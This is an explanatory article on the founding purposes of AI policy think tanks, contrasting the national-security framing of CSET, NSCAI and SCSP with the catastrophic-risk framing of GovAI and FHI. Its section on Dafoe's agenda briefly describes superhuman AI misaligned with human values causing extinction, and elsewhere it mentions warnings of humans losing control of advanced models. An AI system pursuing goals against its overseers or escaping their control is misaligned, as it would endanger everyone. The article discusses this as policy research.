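# National security and catastrophic risk as founding purposes of AI policy think tanks

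## The two kinds of institute and how they began

AI policy think tanks are research organisations that advise governments, and to some extent companies, on what to do about artificial intelligence. Most are young, and many were founded on one of two views of why AI matters. The first is that AI matters chiefly because it changes the power and safety of states, above all the United States and China. The best-known institute founded on this view is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. The second is that AI matters chiefly because advanced systems could do extreme and perhaps permanent harm to humanity. The leading institute founded on this view is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded at Oxford in 2018. The two institutes have shared a major funder, and some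 people have worked at both. Specialists still disagree about whether national security arguments make an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

### What a think tank does

A think tank researches policy questions to inform or change what governments and other institutions do. A university department may study the same questions, but its members write mainly for other scholars. The two differ more in their audience than in where they are based. CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, but its founding director chose offices next to the Capitol and, in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, described dealing with lawmakers and policymakers as critical to the centre's goals.

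Lobby groups also try to change policy, but they start from an outcome that their members or clients want, whereas a think tank is supposed to draw its conclusions from its research. The word "nonpartisan" recurs in these institutes' mission statements, partly as a promise to do this. The promise is harder to keep for an institute that began with a firm view of what the problem was.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a government body with a legal mandate, which think tanks lack, although people often mention it alongside them. Congress created it in 2018 through a clause in the annual defence bill, and Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners. According to the *Preface* to its final report, the commission held five public plenary sessions and answered more than two dozen freedom-of-information requests, duties that no private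 institute has. It could only advise, but it drafted legislative text and executive orders for others to adopt, and Congress had taken up a number of its recommendations before the final report came out. It belongs in this history because its chairman and many of its staff went on to start a think tank, and because its final report contains the fullest statement of the national-security case.

### Founding frames

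A founding frame is the account of a problem, its cause and its remedy that an organisation's founders gave in its founding documents as the reason for setting it up. The idea comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable and memorable in a text. He wrote that frames serve to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American journalists during the cold war presented a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

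Entman cautioned that a text need not perform all four functions, and that what its writer omits can shape the reader's view as much as what the writer includes. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. A founding document is therefore good evidence of how the founders presented their institute to a particular audience, but much weaker evidence of what the staff believed five years later.

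The national-security frame is easier to fill in because one short text performs all four functions. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, introduced the NSCAI's final report of March 2021. The catastrophic-risk frame has no single equivalent, so the right-hand column below draws on GovAI's description of its own work and on Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, in which the foundation explained why it funded CSET's launch.

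| Function | National-security frame | Catastrophic-risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | The United States is not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI | Advanced AI could cause extreme harm to humanity, at the limit extinction |
| Naming the cause | China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade; hostile use of AI by states, criminals and terrorists; slow adoption by the US government | Accidents, deliberate misuse and arms-race dynamics, at a time when companies and governments face hard decisions about a technology they poorly understand |
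| Judging it morally | AI is a contest of values, and China's use of it for surveillance and repression shows what is at stake | The loss would fall on everyone and might be permanent, so preventing it matters more than who comes out ahead |
| Proposing a remedy | Win the competition, through White House leadership, research money, skilled people and chip factories at home | Responsible development by companies, regulation, international coordination, and decisions about who gets compute (the computing power, and so the chips, that AI needs) |

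The moral entry in the right-hand column of the table has the weakest support. GovAI describes its work in terms of benefits and risks, without blaming anyone. The judgement in the table follows from the idea of a permanent loss to humanity, which philosophers developed before there were AI policy institutes to adopt it. Explicit moral judgement is common on the left-hand side. Schmidt and Work, for example, called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes individual liberty.

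Much of the difference between the two accounts is whether there is an adversary. In the commission's account, the danger is falling behind one. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* therefore recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics and modernise its export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of certain technology abroad. In the catastrophic-risk account, the danger is the technology together with the haste of the people building it, so a careless ally could cause a disaster as easily as a rival could.

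The remedies can conflict. Schmidt and Work wanted Americans to "embrace the AI competition", partly because competition speeds up innovation. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had warned that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make accidents and arms races much worse. The commissioners' letter also doesn't mention people losing control of an AI system, while GovAI describes its work without discussing which country ought to lead.

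### The institutes built on national security

Georgetown University founded CSET, the main security think tank, in January 2019. When it announced the centre, the university promised analysis of "the national security implications of emerging technologies" and called it the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He was also an NSCAI commissioner, so he helped to write the government's main statement of the security case. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff.

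The NSCAI's successor is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit founded in October 2021. It says it aims to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness, and its *What We Do* describes 2025 to 2030 as the critical window for winning a "techno-economic competition". Schmidt chairs SCSP, as he did the commission, and its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, was the commission's executive director, according to his SCSP biography. Federal News Network's *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China* found many former commission employees on the staff when SCSP issued its first report in 2022. The founders widened the subject from AI to other technologies, and from national security to the economy and society. They modelled the project on a Rockefeller project of the 1950s that tried to build a national consensus on the challenges of the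 cold war.

Two older institutes came to AI from general work on defence and policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which opened in Washington in 2007, says its purpose is to develop "strong, pragmatic, and principled national security and defense policies". Its technology programme applies that purpose to AI. RAND, based in Santa Monica, California, is by far the oldest of the group. It grew out of research for the US Air Force and has been independent since 1948, but it now states a broader mission of improving policy and decision-making through research. Its AI work is now based at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which RAND says builds on two earlier centres in its division for global and emerging risks. Neither institute was founded to work on AI, since both are older than the AI policy debate. They are on the security side because of the work they have long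 done and the officials who read it.

### The institutes built on catastrophic risk

The Future of Humanity Institute came first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of those prospects. It was more an academic research institute than a think tank, and it matters here mostly because the catastrophic risk frame took shape there and GovAI began there.

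GovAI's forerunners were a research group on the global politics of AI, which started at Yale in 2016, and a Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, and GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. It says it aims to help governments, technology companies and other key institutions make better decisions about AI by doing research and training people entering the field. Ben Garfinkel now leads it.

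The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is the youngest of the group. It started in 2023 inside Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its founders wanted to reduce the risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It is now a separate organisation in Washington, near the officials and congressional staff CSET set out to reach.

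### Where the labels mislead

Georgetown announced CSET without mentioning China, although some readers may know the centre only for its work on that country. Georgetown said that policymakers wanted advice on AI faster than anyone could supply it, and that technologists and policymakers each tended to miss the details of the other's work. In the interview, Matheny spoke of "competing nations", and China came up only in a new colleague's former job title. His list of first research questions included how such nations could avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation, and he wanted countries to cooperate on safety even as they competed. China still mattered to CSET because it was the main concern of the people the centre meant to advise. Open Philanthropy referred to this indirectly when it said that CSET would assess developments in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities".

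The foundation also filed its grant to CSET under potential risks from advanced AI. It said it hoped well-advised officials would take accidents and arms races more seriously. CSET is therefore a national-security institute by its stated purpose and audience, but also a catastrophic-risk project by its first funder's reasoning. Both descriptions date from early 2019, and CSET staff reviewed the foundation's page before publication, so nobody was hiding the catastrophic-risk reasoning from CSET.

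GovAI is not a pure case either. Before he turned to AI, Dafoe was a professor at Yale who worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for war, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. His 2018 research agenda, GovAI's founding document, lists war between great powers among the dangers. By 2025, GovAI was describing its central focus as threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose "to security", but that later wording is poor evidence of its purpose in 2018. GovAI also uses the word differently from CSET. For GovAI the threat comes from AI systems, while for much of CSET's work it comes from a rival state that uses them.

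Even the argument that superiority is different from safety came from the security side. Open Philanthropy took it from *Technology Roulette*, which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, wrote for CNAS. Although the NSCAI emphasised winning, it also recommended that Washington declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The labels are a more reliable record of what each institute's founders put first than of everything its researchers have written.

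### Timeline

- 1948: RAND becomes an independent organisation.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2007: CNAS opens in Washington.
- 2016–2017: Research groups on AI governance start at Yale and then at Oxford.
- 2018: Dafoe founds GovAI and publishes its research agenda. Congress creates the NSCAI.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards the grant that launches CSET. The public announcement follows on 28 February, the date of Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.
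- March 2021: The NSCAI issues its final report.
- 2021: GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit. In October the SCSP begins work.
- July 2022: Matheny becomes president of RAND after a period in the White House, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023).
- 2023: The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy starts.
- April 2024: Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute.
- September 2025: Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team and once a research affiliate of GovAI, becomes CSET's interim head, as announced in CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She later takes the post outright.
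- November 2025: Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving.
- Early 2026: In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner lists the US and Chinese technology sectors and the security implications of frontier AI among the year's research priorities.
- By 1 October 2026: The White House has an accord on AI safety that favours independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. It compels no company to adopt either, which is the complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

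## The case for building on national security

CSET's founders thought an institute could improve government decisions about AI by giving security officials good evidence on questions they were already asking. They reasoned roughly that AI changes how armed forces and intelligence services work, and that governments will act on it whether or not anyone advises them well. They also thought that officials listen to evidence when it bears on a decision they face, and that many of those decisions in Washington in 2019 concerned China. An institute that understood both AI and China could therefore improve some of those decisions and prevent some of the worst ones.

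*Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) gives the fullest account of this reasoning. It is an interview with Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, from when the centre was about six months old. She gave it to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. The setting was friendly, and the host told listeners that CSET's largest donor also funded 80,000 Hours. But many listeners cared most about the long-term dangers of AI, so Toner had little to gain from playing up China.

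### How AI changes security

Toner began with the history of war. Guns changed how armies fought and how commanders organised and supplied them, and aircraft and nuclear weapons changed how states dealt with each other. She thought that handling such changes well could make unintended wars less likely. Her example was the First World War, when one country putting its army on trains may have pushed its neighbours to mobilise too, though she said she hadn't checked the history. She named RAND in the early cold war as a model, because its researchers worked out what nuclear weapons meant for deterrence. On this view, a security institute exists to prevent wars as well as to help its own side win them.

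Toner compared AI to electricity. Armies did not gain much from electrically powered weapons, but electricity changed their communications, transport and supply chains. She expected AI to spread through the armed forces in the same way, and thought people inside and outside the Pentagon paid too much attention to autonomous weapons. The defence department was "basically one huge back office", and she expected AI to reach its logistics, personnel and finance systems well before it reached the battlefield. She guessed that in 50 or 100 years, the way the department stored and shared its data would look more important than any robot.

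Wiblin and Harris summed up one of her conclusions as the view that talk of an AI arms race was premature. One reason was that the machine-learning systems of 2019 were brittle and easy to fool, and enemies on a battlefield would try to fool them. That reason is now dated, but her other reason did not depend on how good the systems were. One can count a country's nuclear weapons and list their types, but there is no such count for a technology that gradually improves all kinds of software. Asking who will "get" AI first is therefore as odd as asking who got electricity first. It is more useful to ask who will put AI to widespread use, and for what.

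Her colleague Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military, went further on *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast on which both appeared. Kania called the arms-race framing "wrong and misleading", because the economic and social effects of AI might matter more in the near term than the military ones. But she also said that the United States had not really recognised the competitive challenge from China and still seemed to take its leadership in new technologies for granted.

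### Why advise a government that might do better to stay out

The host asked Toner whether the US government might be too poorly coordinated to do any good, and should leave AI to companies. She replied that the government would act anyway, sometimes on particular uses, such as self-driving cars, and sometimes more broadly, such as by limiting foreign students or companies' foreign partners. CSET aimed to make those actions more likely to have the effects that officials intended. She didn't want a "grand AI strategy" and doubted that anyone could carry one out.

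On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Toner gave an example, which she called "a little bit farcical", of how poor the reasons for government action can be. The Obama administration published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016. These seem to have helped persuade Chinese officials that they needed a plan too, and they issued one in 2017. By then the US administration had changed, and people in Washington began to argue that the United States needed an AI strategy because China had one.

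In June 2019, Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up to weigh the risks of engagement with China. The agenda in the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) lists her on a panel on US–China competition in AI, beside Kania and Jeffrey Ding, who led GovAI's work on China. The commissioners wanted to know whether the government should restrict exchanges with China. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the main thing she wanted the commissioners to remember was that AI is not a widget to "lock safely within the US's borders".

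She suggested testing a statement about AI by replacing the term with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still made sense, a trick she credited to Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Few people would propose export controls on advanced statistics. She argued that restricting a technology makes sense only if it can be contained and the researchers who work on it accept that it should be. Rocketry meets both conditions, since a rocket is more or less a missile and rocket engineers know it. Machine learning met neither in 2019, when researchers published almost everything, built on free software from large companies, and would have resented secrecy.

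Toner therefore expected restrictions both to fail and to do harm. The US government counts a foreign national's work on controlled technology in an American laboratory as an export, so export controls on AI research would also have restricted foreign researchers in the United States. Many of the best researchers would have gone to Canada or Britain, or home to China. Toner attached to her testimony a chart of where inventors with patents move, which by her reading showed a net gain of about 190,000 inventors for the United States and a net loss of about 50,000 for China. She noted that patent holders are not AI researchers, but guessed that a chart of AI researchers would look similar.

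She argued against restricting access to a whole field of research. She accepted that a state might keep a particular trained model or dataset secret, and pointed out that controls on some military software already existed. Her argument also did not cover chips, which are physical goods made by few companies. CSET researchers were writing about export controls on chips by 2020.

The comparison with electricity also casts doubt on CSET's own influence. If AI is too general for any government to contain, a small institute may not be able to steer it either. The host asked what a group studying electricity and security in the late 19th century could usefully have done. Toner admitted that she had not thought about the question enough. Her best suggestion was that such a group might have worked out in advance how faster communication between commanders and their units would change war. That would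 have helped generals, but it would have fallen far short of changing the course of history.

### What officials will listen to

Her main answer was to keep CSET's ambitions modest. She told Wiblin and Harris that officials have too much work, cover too many subjects, and often cannot tell sound technical analysis from an oversimplified cliché. She expected most of CSET's value to come from having time to establish the facts and write down options specific enough for an official to adopt, rather than from brilliant new ideas. On immigration, for instance, everyone in the field knew that the United States should admit more AI researchers and that any immigration bill would fail in Congress, so CSET looked for changes to visa and green-card procedures that agencies could make without a new law.

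CSET's staff spent several months on each long research project, wrote it up as a report with a shorter version for busy readers, and used the publication as a reason to brief officials. They also gave quick answers to narrow questions from particular offices. The centre also set out to train people who understood both machine learning and government and could later take official posts. *Our Research* still lists preparing "a new generation of decision-makers" among CSET's aims.

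CSET's *Funding Policy* describes the centre's work as "data-driven analysis" and says "We do not advocate for policies". The distinction is narrow, since the same policy allows researchers to assess which actions would promote security interests, and in 2019 Toner described the centre's mission as producing analysis and policy recommendations. CSET does not lobby for a recommendation after making it. That restriction is probably worthwhile for an institute whose influence depends on officials trusting its facts, though it leaves others to campaign for the policy.

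In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner offered some evidence that the approach works. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET staff asked officials how they would enforce the controls and whether they had the data to do so. Another agency, choosing between terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model" for an influential document, told CSET that one of its explainers had directly shaped the choice. Toner also said that officials valued the centre's reports because they were public and could be shared with a link, whereas internal studies are often classified. Toner, who heads the centre, chose these examples herself. They show that officials used its work, but it is harder to know whether their decisions were better for it.

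### Why the questions were about China

Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that many of CSET's first topics came from conversations with officials, and that much of what those officials wanted to discuss was US–China competition. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she explained that American defence planners had recently shifted their main focus from terrorism to rival powers, chiefly China and Russia. China's success in AI made it more conspicuous, but the planners would have been watching it anyway.

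Six years later, she made the point more sharply to ChinaTalk. Around 2017, she said, people in AI would give her technical reasons why there was no AI race with China, and security officials treated those reasons as irrelevant. "The competition was never about AI", she said; the whole US security establishment was organised around rivalry with China, and AI was one part of it. If she was right, nobody could have talked Washington out of the rivalry by showing that AI was not worth racing for. But an adviser could still show officials that a particular measure, such as closing off AI research, would weaken their own side.

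An institute can serve officials who care about competition without sharing all their fears. Toner, for example, was less alarmed about China than many of the people she advised. She found the Chinese government's surveillance in Xinjiang deeply troubling, but in 2019 she had not heard a convincing argument that Chinese surveillance technology threatened American security, and she thought it might be better to treat it as a human rights issue. She also told the commissioners that the United States could not "out-China China" and should lean on its liberal and democratic values.

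This step of the argument depends most on when it was made. In 2025 Toner was no longer sure that competition with China was the main aim of the US security establishment. The choice of audience has held up better than the choice of subject. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. An institute that had spent seven years learning to talk to intelligence officials was well placed for this change.

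### The openly competitive version

The NSCAI's commissioners, who included CSET's founding director, began from many of the same premises but reached a more combative conclusion. Their task was also narrower. *The Final Report* quotes their mandate from Congress, which was to advance AI so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Given that mandate, the commission was always likely to write a national strategy.

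In the executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners agreed with Toner that AI is not a single invention like a stealth bomber, and that the race to the moon is a poor comparison. But they also wrote that AI is "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity", though they used Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" to explain AI. The disagreement affects how much speed matters. The commissioners believed that advances in AI build on each other and "confer significant first-mover advantages". If they were right, a country that falls behind early may stay behind, and moving fast is worth the drawbacks. If AI spreads more as electricity did, being first matters less than having the people, institutions and infrastructure to use it well.

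Schmidt and Work concluded in their letter that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They took from Henry Kissinger the idea that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and argued from it for making large decisions immediately. CSET's founders responded to the same lack of knowledge by trying to reduce it. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted a technology council under the vice president and $32 billion a year of non-defence spending on AI research by 2026.

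The two programmes overlapped in many details. Like Toner, the commissioners wanted easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants and better testing of AI systems. They did not want to cut China off completely either. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they wrote that the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology. Schmidt and Work wanted the country to "race together with partners" where an AI breakthrough would benefit everyone, as with vaccines.

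SCSP, the commission's private successor, states the competitive view most plainly. Its founding rationale says that "Competition is SCSP's organizing principle" and that "There will be winners and losers." Toner used almost the same phrase about competition with China, but she was describing the officials she advised, while SCSP's founders adopted the principle themselves. They also acknowledged that without China, many of the new technologies could be seen as matters for collaboration or mere commerce.

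SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), subtitled "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory", is no softer in tone. A mission to win has the advantage of giving officials a goal, whereas CSET mostly tells them the likely effects of a given policy. But staff at an institute that exists to help one side win will find it awkward to report that a contest is not worth winning. In her testimony, Toner came close to telling the commissioners this about restricting access to AI research. Whether competition also raises the risk of catastrophe is a separate dispute.

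### The questions that officials don't ask

An institute that answers the questions officials already have may never get to the ones that matter most. The best evidence for this objection is in Toner's interview. The host asked whether anyone at CSET thought about systems that could learn general reasoning and apply it in new areas as people do. "Not something that I consider in my day job", she answered. She said there was "healthy skepticism" about the idea in Washington, and that CSET wanted to be useful for decisions in the near term. Seven years later, officials were facing a question that CSET had set aside at its founding because they weren't yet asking it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, the former White House official Chris McGuire described mounting calls for a US–China agreement on AI safety, after leading AI companies warned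 that humans could soon lose control of advanced models. McGuire thought a deal extremely unlikely for now.

CSET replies that officials set only part of its agenda. According to its funding policy, staff also look for areas where more analysis would help, whether or not anyone has asked. Toner said in 2019 that even when a topic came from officials, CSET chose the framing and the exact question. An adviser in the room can also widen the discussion. She cited Robert Caro's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Robert Kennedy influenced the decisions because he was thinking about civilians more than the others were. CSET did some of this from the start, urging the US standards agency, NIST, to build a national test bed for AI and to develop technical standards for safety and reliability, which would be useful to anyone worried about accidents.

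The reply works well for questions close to what officials already care about, such as whether a military system is reliable. It works less well for questions that officials think fanciful, because an adviser who keeps raising them may lose the trust that earned them access. In 2019 CSET was free to study general-purpose reasoning systems but chose not to. That may have been the right choice for a new institute with a reputation to build, but it left the work to others.

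### The risks that nobody can measure yet

Evidence-based methods are biased towards risks that already appear in data. CSET divided its research staff into two teams, one of which gathered published papers, investments, job advertisements and CVs as data for the other. Such records are very useful for finding out where AI researchers move or what the Chinese military buys, but they contain nothing about an accident with a system that no one has built. RAND, Toner's model, is an awkward precedent for relying on data, because its strategists had none on wars between nuclear powers and worked out much of what they knew about deterrence by reasoning about a war that had never happened.

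Toner's answer, in a Q&A that CSET published in September 2025, is that researchers can now often do grounded work on advanced AI systems that exist or could be built in the foreseeable future. Previously, she said, they had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones. She told ChinaTalk that the gap between the systems people could test and the hypothetical ones had narrowed in two years. CSET had held a workshop in July 2025 on whether AI could automate AI research, and was hiring someone to work on frontier AI. Most of her team, she added, were not "AGI-pilled", meaning that they were not convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close or would change everything. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. CSET has no house view on AGI's timing or impact, so both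 sceptical and worried researchers can publish.

This is a good reason to expect better work from CSET now. It is a weaker defence of the original design, because it concedes that the institute could not study the danger properly until it came into view. How much harm the wait does depends on how fast AI improves. Toner's best guess in 2025 was that progress would stay "jagged", with systems very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would slow things down and give governments time to experiment and adapt. She did not rule out automated researchers making ten years of progress in six months. She said policymakers would find that very hard to deal with, because they would have no time to form a commission, write a report and debate it in the next session.

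## The case for building on catastrophic risk

Allan Dafoe wanted GovAI to start its research before the danger was apparent and before there was much data. He thought AI might become powerful enough within a few decades to cause a permanent disaster, that companies and governments acting alone had too little reason to prevent one, and that the institutions needed to prevent it would take years to design. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), another interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that researchers should look for their keys where they think they dropped them, "not where the lamplight is".

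Dafoe (2018) made the case most fully in *AI Governance*, GovAI's founding text. In about fifty pages, he listed the questions he wanted a new field to answer, and said he would not tell readers which ones to work on first.

### Why extreme risks

Dafoe focused on extreme risks from advanced AI, by which he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. He did not claim that these risks were likely or mattered most. He gave three reasons for studying risks more than opportunities: people often need to anticipate risks sooner, markets are often less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

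None of this explains why anyone should study extreme risks instead of moderate ones. Dafoe said he chose extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who "prioritize addressing extreme stakes", including many in effective altruism. This was candid, but it gives people outside that group no reason to agree. CSET also took many of its early questions from its audience, but that audience was in government.

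Dafoe's discussion of timing relied on a survey of AI researchers that he had helped run. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outperform all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two decades. Dafoe cautioned in a footnote that the respondents had no known skill at forecasting. But his argument required only that nobody could rule out such AI arriving soon.

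Dafoe then asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. In this scenario, nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. He wanted researchers to work out beforehand what to tell the laboratory, governments and the public. Dafoe (2018) had written of "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline" in the abstract of a talk that January, *Governing the AI Revolution*.

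### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, one of which he called robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, automated manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to a few leaders and make those leaders very hard to remove. He told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments had fallen because soldiers would not fire on their fellow citizens. A ruler with autonomous weapons might not need the soldiers' consent.

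Another risk was war between great powers, possibly nuclear. A state might attack first because it expected AI to make its rival much stronger, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage. In the interview, Dafoe worried that AI, combined with satellite images and undersea sensors, could reveal the locations of most missile submarines and mobile launchers. Nuclear states depend on these to retaliate after a first strike. If the submarines and launchers became easy to find and faster missiles left less time to decide, leaders would have more reason to launch early.

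Most people associate GovAI's founders with the danger that superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values could cause extinction or another permanent loss. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) argued that the risk comes from deploying a system that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them. The system need not be malevolent, and deploying it may be impossible to undo. Dafoe thought the risk was much greater if laboratories or countries were racing, because safety work takes time.

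Humanity could escape all of these and still lose much of what it cares about through what Dafoe called value erosion from competition. Companies and countries repeatedly have to choose between what they value and what keeps them competitive, and those that choose their values fall behind. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe, then at Google DeepMind, said that when one group gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources.

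Of Dafoe's four risks, only misalignment requires AI that is broadly superhuman. Anyone at RAND would have been familiar with the risk of war, and some readers at CSET would have worried about the risk of totalitarianism. Dafoe differed in treating all four as dangers to everyone, and he left how much it matters whether the United States or China leads as an open research question.

### Harms that fall on other people

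Dafoe argued that all four risks are negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people who didn't cause them. A factory owner who pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream bear most of the damage, so the owner pollutes more than those people would accept. Likewise, a company that releases an unsafe AI system gets all the revenue but would bear only a small part of the harm if the system caused a global disaster. Even well-informed managers may therefore take more risk than the rest of humanity would want.

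Dafoe's argument for studying extreme risks is better than the one about readership. Taxes and lawsuits can remedy ordinary externalities when a government or court can identify the damage and reach whoever caused it. Dafoe expected harms from AI to be hard to predict and to cross borders and generations, so no single government could reach everyone responsible, and future victims could neither vote nor sue. He concluded that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and that without them safety might take "a technical miracle". If he was right, dealing with the risks required political scientists as well as safety engineers.

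The argument fits some of the risks better than others. A dictator who uses AI to crush opponents harms them on purpose, so a tax on side effects would not stop the harm. Developers would die along with everyone else in an extinction, so they have some reason to be careful. Dafoe knew that incentives might be adequate. He listed the views that companies already have good reason to build safe systems, that they will after a few accidents, and that humanity will muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons. He asked researchers to find out which was right.

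### What researchers should find out

Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared the work to building a city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel, someone has to understand what developers and residents want and where they will clash, and someone has to draw a plan they could all accept.

Research on the *technical landscape* covers what AI systems could do, whether new abilities will arrive gradually or suddenly, and how far one can forecast progress from inputs such as data, talent and compute, which GovAI's researchers later studied at length. It also covers the cost of safety. Dafoe described one view that preventing catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, another that it adds 10–100%, and a pessimistic view that it costs more than the system itself. Fairly normal rules may be enough if safety is cheap and being slightly behind a rival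 matters little, but governments may have to take drastic action if safety is expensive and the leader takes nearly everything.

*AI politics* is the study of how companies, governments and the public will compete and cooperate. Dafoe included domestic questions such as unemployment and surveillance, and economic questions such as whether the dominance of a few firms would lead countries to protect national champions. He thought international security was potentially the most important part.

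Under *ideal governance*, researchers ask what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe admitted that this was the least developed part of the agenda, and it also contains the agenda's hardest problem. Preventing a catastrophe might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, but a would-be totalitarian would want the same powers. Dafoe did not claim to have solved this problem, but he asked which arrangements would infringe least on freedom and pointed to elections, independent courts and federalism as protections that countries had already tried.

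He had practical reasons for starting on ideals early. Governments may cooperate more readily if they can see an outcome they would accept. Some promises, such as a commitment to share the wealth from AI, are also easier to make while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them.

An official drafting a bill would have found little to use here. Dafoe seems to have noticed the gap, because in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, he added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

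### Securitisation and races

A government securitises AI when it treats its research and development as a matter of national security. In 2018 most basic AI research was open, but Dafoe thought this could change if officials came to see AI as a strategic asset or a catastrophic danger. He asked what legal tools states had for taking control of AI companies, and how the companies and their researchers would respond.

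He also saw a case for secrecy. He thought that if a race was likely, and a close race was more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it was "arguably" better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. The following year Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, whom he had thanked for her comments on the agenda, argued against restrictions, although she meant restrictions on a whole field of science and he meant the leaders' own capabilities. Even so, the catastrophic-risk agenda was more favorable to restriction on this question than she was.

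Dafoe defined a technology race as a situation in which being ahead of others brings large gains. A developer that fears a rival will release first has a reason to stop testing before it is satisfied, even if both developers know that this is dangerous. One of the questions Dafoe most wanted answered was whether a narrower lead increases the danger, as a formal model by some of his Oxford colleagues suggested.

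Dafoe also thought that people could start a race by talking about one. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world alarmed security specialists in many countries. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that Putin had made it apparently off the cuff, while congratulating Russian students on their science projects at a televised event. Putin had added that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, but this got much less attention. Dafoe worried that a government could start racing without believing in a race itself, just because it thought its rival did.

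He was fairly pessimistic about reaching an agreement. He thought it would be harder with AI than with other technologies to agree on what compliance means and to check it quickly, and that states would have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if someone else cheated. He hoped that shared fear of an existential risk might outweigh these obstacles. He also took hope from the "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West, compared with earlier arms races. That second reason for hope now looks weak, as McGuire's doubts about a deal in 2026 suggest.

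Dafoe sketched four kinds of international agency, each with more power than the one before. The first would only set safety standards, which he called "almost certainly worth pursuing". The second would also inspect and rule on violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and the third could enforce its own rulings. The fourth would hold a monopoly on dangerous AI, much like the one American planners in 1946 wanted an international authority to have over atomic materials.

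### Why experts may matter more than recommendations

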